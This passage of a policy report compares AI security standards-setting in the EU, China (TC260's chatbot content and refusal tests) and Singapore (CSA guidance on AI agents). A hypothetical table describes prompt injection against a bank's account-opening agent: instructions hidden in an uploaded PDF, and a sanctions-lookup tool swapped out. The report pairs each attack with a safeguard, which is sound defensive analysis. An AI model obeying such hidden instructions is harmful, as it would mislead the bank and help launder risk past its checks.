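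In a January 2026 presentation, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2026) said that its right to give an opinion on draft standards has "limited teeth" and that only professional standards writers can afford to take part. National standards organisations hold the votes, and ETUC doesn't have the 34 experts it would need to lobby them all.

The national votes and the Commission's assessment are stronger safeguards because either can stop a bad standard, but they come late in the process. An official checking prEN 18282 can see whether it covers data poisoning, but would struggle to find out whether the working group had dropped a stricter test a year earlier because one company's expert said it cost too much.

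On 25 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration by the European Commission. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) says the Commission makes real checks on the standards before it approves them. Anjinho still made non-binding suggestions for how the Commission could encourage more openness at the standards bodies.

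The Commission's main argument against stricter rules is that a ban on conflicts of interest, like the one for its own expert groups, would exclude the AI companies whose knowledge the committee needs. This is a good reason to avoid a ban, but it is a poor argument against publishing the experts' employers and clients, since an expert from an AI company could stay on the committee and readers of the draft would know whose interests to keep in mind.

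## State-led AI security guidance in China and Singapore

In China and Singapore, a government body directs most of the work on AI security guidance, and companies contribute to a text that officials control. The EU, by contrast, leaves the details of its AI law to a committee it doesn't control. China's internet regulator uses a technical standard to help decide which chatbots the public may use, while Singapore's cyber agency publishes voluntary advice for companies.

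### TC260 and the Cyberspace Administration

National Technical Committee 260 (TC260) writes China's cyber security standards, including those that define a safe chatbot. It belongs to the Standardization Administration, which is in charge of all national standards, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) coordinates its work. The CAC also regulates the internet, including what people may publish on it, and decides whether a chatbot can open to the public.

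TC260's broadest document on AI is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published on 15 September 2025, a year after the first version. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), an article in a state newspaper, reports that the government drafted it with professional institutions, research organisations and leading companies. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, written for European standards organisations, reports that the new version gives detailed technical recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life.

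The Framework is only guidance, useful to outsiders mainly as a sign of what Chinese experts worry about and which standards TC260 may write next. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and people losing control of AI, alongside the Communist Party's "unwavering focus" on content. The CAC published the text in Chinese and English. In a statement reproduced in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, it presented the Framework as a contribution to international cooperation on AI safety.

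### How a technical document became a condition of offering a service

In July 2023 the CAC and six other government bodies issued interim rules for generative AI services open to the public. A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. TC260 later specified how safe a model's answers had to be, which the rules had not done.

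In October 2023, TC260 published a draft technical document for comment. The draft lists 31 risks and bans training data from any source with more than 5% illegal or inappropriate content, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*. TC260 issued the final document in early 2024 and then developed it into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. The government published the standard on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November.

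The "T" in the standard's number means it is recommended, so companies don't have to follow it unless something else makes them. Here, much of the pressure to follow it comes from the filing procedure. The introduction to the standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), lists filing, registration, testing and evaluation among the standard's uses. Companies could try to satisfy officials in another way, but few would want to, because officials already have a checklist.

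One requirement is that at least 90% of a model's answers contain none of the 31 risks. An appendix describes how to test this:

1. The tester builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions, which covers all 31 risks and every language and medium the service supports, and updates it at least once a month.
2. People check the model's answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn at random.
3. The tester also checks answers to at least 1,000 randomly drawn questions by technical means, such as searching for keywords.
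4. The model passes if at least 90% of the answers are acceptable in both checks.

The test applies to the model's own output, so a company can't pass by adding a filter that catches bad answers before the user sees them.

The appendix also has a test for refusals. The tester draws at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and 300 that it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. The second group includes questions about China's system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by having its chatbot avoid politics altogether. The chatbot's answers also have to be acceptable in the first test.

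The samples are large enough to be informative. A model with 88% acceptable answers would have only about a 3% chance of reaching 90% in a check of 1,000 answers. A bigger weakness is that a company assessing itself can write its own questions, and easy questions would produce a high score. The standard is also meant as a reference for regulators and outside testers, who could ask harder questions.

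The standard's translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, think it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given "cutthroat competition" and the speed at which Chinese companies release models. One such measure is getting consent from everyone whose personal information appears in the training data, which would be nearly impossible for a model trained on much of the web.

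### Where "security" includes control of content

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". TC260's English title for the standard uses "security", but CSET mostly translates the word as "safety" because the text deals more with accidents and unforeseen problems than with sabotage.

The first of the standard's five risk categories is content that violates "socialist core values". This includes content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the national image, undermines national unity, or promotes terrorism or pornography. The other categories cover discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. In a note on TC260's 2024 *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, CSET points out that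 many countries recognise risks such as bias and the disclosure of personal information, but that the rules on China's political system and history are specific to its censored internet.

The standard does include AI security in the sense of protection from attack, but it measures content far more closely.

| Subject | What the company has to do | What an assessor would check |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Keep at least 90% free of the 31 risks | Answers to at least 1,000 questions, by hand and by technical means |
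| Training data | Reject any source with more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content, and filter the rest | At least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, of which 96% must be acceptable |
| Backdoors | Inspect the model regularly and deal with any that it finds | Whether the company has a method and records of using it |
| Injection attacks, data theft and adversarial attacks | Monitor what users put into the model | Whether the company has a detection method and logs |

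The question bank must have at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two categories. But none of the 31 risks is an attack on the model, and the assessor doesn't have to try a prompt injection. A chatbot could therefore pass every numerical test and still follow instructions hidden in a web page.

Companies must also screen what users type and suspend service to anyone who enters forbidden content too often. The appendix recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, for the safety assessment.

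The government justifies the standard by saying that generative AI has created many new cyber security risks, which make minimum requirements urgent. The standard's emphasis on content is consistent with that reason if political content counts as a security risk. But because of that emphasis, a Chinese company's pass under the standard is weak evidence that its model would resist an attacker. CAISI's hijacking tests on GLM-5.2 are much better evidence about resistance to attack.

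### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

On 28 October 2025 the Standing Committee of China's legislature added an article on AI to the 2016 Cybersecurity Law. Some committee members, local governments and members of the public had proposed that the law respond to the rapid development of AI, according to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*. The amended law took effect on 1 January 2026.

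The Library of Congress's *China* (2026) summarises the new Article 20, under which the state will support basic AI research, algorithms, training data and computing power, and encourage the use of AI in cyber defence. Article 20 also calls for better ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The law firm Linklaters notes that the support for research echoes China's existing AI policies.

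Article 20 sets tasks for the state but gives companies no specific duties. It may still matter later, because ministries can cite it when they write rules for their own sectors. Caixin's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) describes the amendment as part of a move towards sector-specific regulation.

The amendment also raises maximum fines, which has a more immediate effect. An ordinary network operator that neglects its cyber security duties can now be fined up to 2 million yuan (about $286,000), up from 100,000, if the consequences are grave, such as a large data leak. For operators of critical infrastructure, the maximum rises from 1 million to 10 million yuan if the consequences are especially grave. These fines are small for a company the size of Alibaba, which would probably lose far more if it couldn't launch a new model.

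The law also now covers any activity overseas that endangers China's cyber security. Previously, it covered only foreign attacks and other harmful activities aimed at the country's critical infrastructure. The new wording could be read broadly, and a foreign AI company would have trouble knowing in advance which activities it covers.

### Singapore's guidelines and companion guide

The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA), part of the Prime Minister's Office, oversees the country's cyber security and helps protect its critical infrastructure. Britain's NCSC has some of the same duties. The CSA has published two general documents on AI security, both meant for "system owners", the organisations that use AI.

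The *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* (2024) from the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) set out principles for securing an AI system from planning to disposal. They are "not mandatory", though CSA strongly encourages organisations to consider them. The Companion Guide has practical measures and controls that organisations can choose from. CSA describes the guide as "community-driven" and "not prescriptive", and plans to keep updating both documents (*Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing AI Systems*, 2024).

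Companies influenced the text by working with CSA and by responding to a public consultation. CSA worked with AI and cyber security practitioners on the Companion Guide, which the law firm Baker McKenzie describes in *Singapore* as an "open-collaboration resource" that draws on industry and academic work. The consultation ran from 31 July to 15 September 2024 and received 28 submissions from technology companies, security firms and professional associations. CSA said in *Launch of Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) that the feedback had led to clearer advice and closer alignment with international standards. Unlike DSIT with the British code, CSA gave no figures for how many respondents wanted each change.

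Singapore began work on guidance for AI agents before the Five Eyes agencies published theirs. CSA released a draft addendum to the two documents on 22 October 2025. Computer Weekly's *Singapore unveils efforts to govern agentic AI prepare for post quantum era* reports that Josephine Teo, the minister in charge of cyber security, called at the launch for action to govern such technologies "before they govern us". She said agents can decide and act as well as advise, which raises questions about who is accountable when they malfunction or people lose control of them.

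### An AI agent that opens bank accounts

The addendum covers three main use cases: coding assistants, fraud detection and automated client onboarding. The organisation first maps each step the agent takes and looks for points where an attacker could get in. It also uses "taint tracing", marking data from an untrusted source and following it to see what it could influence. Programmers have long used this technique on ordinary software.

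Suppose a bank uses an agent to open accounts for small businesses. This is how the bank might apply the method.

| Step | What an attacker could do | A suitable safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant uploads company documents | Hide instructions to the agent in a PDF | Treat everything in the file as tainted |
| The agent extracts names and addresses | Use the hidden text to make the agent record the company as low-risk | Pass on only the fields the bank needs, and have an ordinary program check their format |
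| The agent looks up the owners on a sanctions list | Replace the lookup tool with one that always reports no match | Let the agent use only tools from an approved register |
| The agent opens the account | Get the false rating into the bank's records | Require an employee to compare the rating with the original documents |

The draft addendum also recommended routing all of the agent's calls to other programs through a central gateway that logs them and can cut off the agent's access if something looks wrong. The log would help the bank investigate a suspicious account, and cutting off access might stop the agent from opening more.

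Mapping the workflow gives the bank a clearer starting point than the Five Eyes agencies' long, unranked list of practices. But taint tracing is harder with a language model than with ordinary software, because once the model has read the applicant's PDF, the hidden text could have influenced anything it writes afterwards. To be safe, the bank would have to treat all that output as tainted until a person or a separate program had checked it.

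### What companies asked Singapore to change

The consultation on the addendum ran until the end of 2025. In its *Response to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) Public Consultation* (2025), the American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore welcomed the agency's confirmation that the addendum wouldn't be mandatory. The chamber asked how companies could detect tainted data without building expensive new systems. It also asked what counts as "adequate" human oversight, especially for irreversible decisions, and how oversight can work at the speed of an agent. These are reasonable questions, and the Five Eyes agencies haven't fully answered the last one either.

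In its *Request for Comment Response* (2025), CrowdStrike asked CSA to identify a baseline set of controls and a stricter tier for more autonomous agents. It also asked for examples of how customers and suppliers divide responsibilities when the customer rents an agent. In the bank's case, the supplier may be the only party that can see how data moves inside the agent. The draft suggested that such customers ask their suppliers better questions, test the agent themselves and formally accept any remaining risk. CrowdStrike thought they should also have a short checklist of what to expect from suppliers.

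Some of CrowdStrike's other suggestions would have helped its business. It sells a security platform that collects data from computers, cloud systems and user accounts. It asked CSA to recommend "unified data layers" and to consider mentioning products that monitor AI, though in the same response it also asked the agency to keep the core guidance "product-neutral". A small agency that relies on industry expertise has to be able to recognise which suggestions would benefit the company making them.

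The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) published its addendum *Securing Agentic AI* on 17 June 2026. The summary line still describes the addendum as a release for public consultation, but the announcement refers to the consultation in the past tense and thanks partners in industry, government and other countries. The announcement doesn't list what CSA changed, so it is hard to tell how much influence any one company had. Industry's influence on the draft is easier to see, because the draft used OWASP's list of threats to AI agents and had a separate control for MCP, a method Anthropic designed for connecting agents to tools.

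### Legal force and openness to foreign companies

| Document | Status in 2026 | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Published in September 2025 | Guidance |
| China's standard GB/T 45654-2025 | In effect since 1 November 2025 | Recommended, but supports filing and registration |
| China's amended Cybersecurity Law | In force since 1 January 2026 | Binding, although Article 20 is addressed to the state |
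| Singapore's guidelines and companion guide | Published in October 2024; CSA still referred readers to them in June 2026 | Not mandatory |
| Singapore's addendum on AI agents | Published after consultation on 17 June 2026 | Not mandatory |

China's standard applies only to generative AI services for the public. Singapore's guidelines cover AI systems in general, including those a factory uses to maintain its machines. The Chinese standard has much more influence within its narrower scope, because a company that wants to launch a chatbot has to deal with the regulator. Singapore relies on companies seeing the benefit of following its guidelines. CSA argues that AI can make the economy more efficient only if users trust it to work as intended and stay secure.

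Foreign companies had little part in drafting the Chinese standard. It lists 41 Chinese drafting organisations, more than half of them companies, including Huawei, Alibaba and DeepSeek. A research institute of the police ministry also took part. Foreigners could read the drafts that TC260 published, but a company on the drafting list can influence a requirement before outsiders see it. The standard also requires companies that use foreign training data to combine it "reasonably" with Chinese data, without giving a ratio.

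In Singapore, American companies could comment directly and through their chamber of commerce, which represents nearly 650 firms. Many of these firms run their Asian business from Singapore. The country has about six million people and depends on foreign technology, so it would gain little from security rules that applied nowhere else. China's market, by contrast, is large enough for companies to adapt to its rules.

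The same difference appears in the sources each government used. CSA drew on the 2023 guidelines from the NCSC and CISA, which Singapore had also signed, and on work by NIST, MITRE and OWASP. AmChamSG wanted it to refer to ISO/IEC 42001 as well. Sotiropoulos's guide to the British code, in turn, lists Singapore's two documents among its references. This borrowing saves companies work, but the documents agree partly because they draw on one another, so a gap in one could easily appear in the others.

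The Chinese standard lists only one indispensable reference, a Chinese glossary of information security terms, even though the CAC talks about international cooperation. An American company offering a chatbot in both countries could use much of its NIST paperwork in Singapore, but for China it would need new question banks and a team that knew which answers about Chinese history were acceptable.
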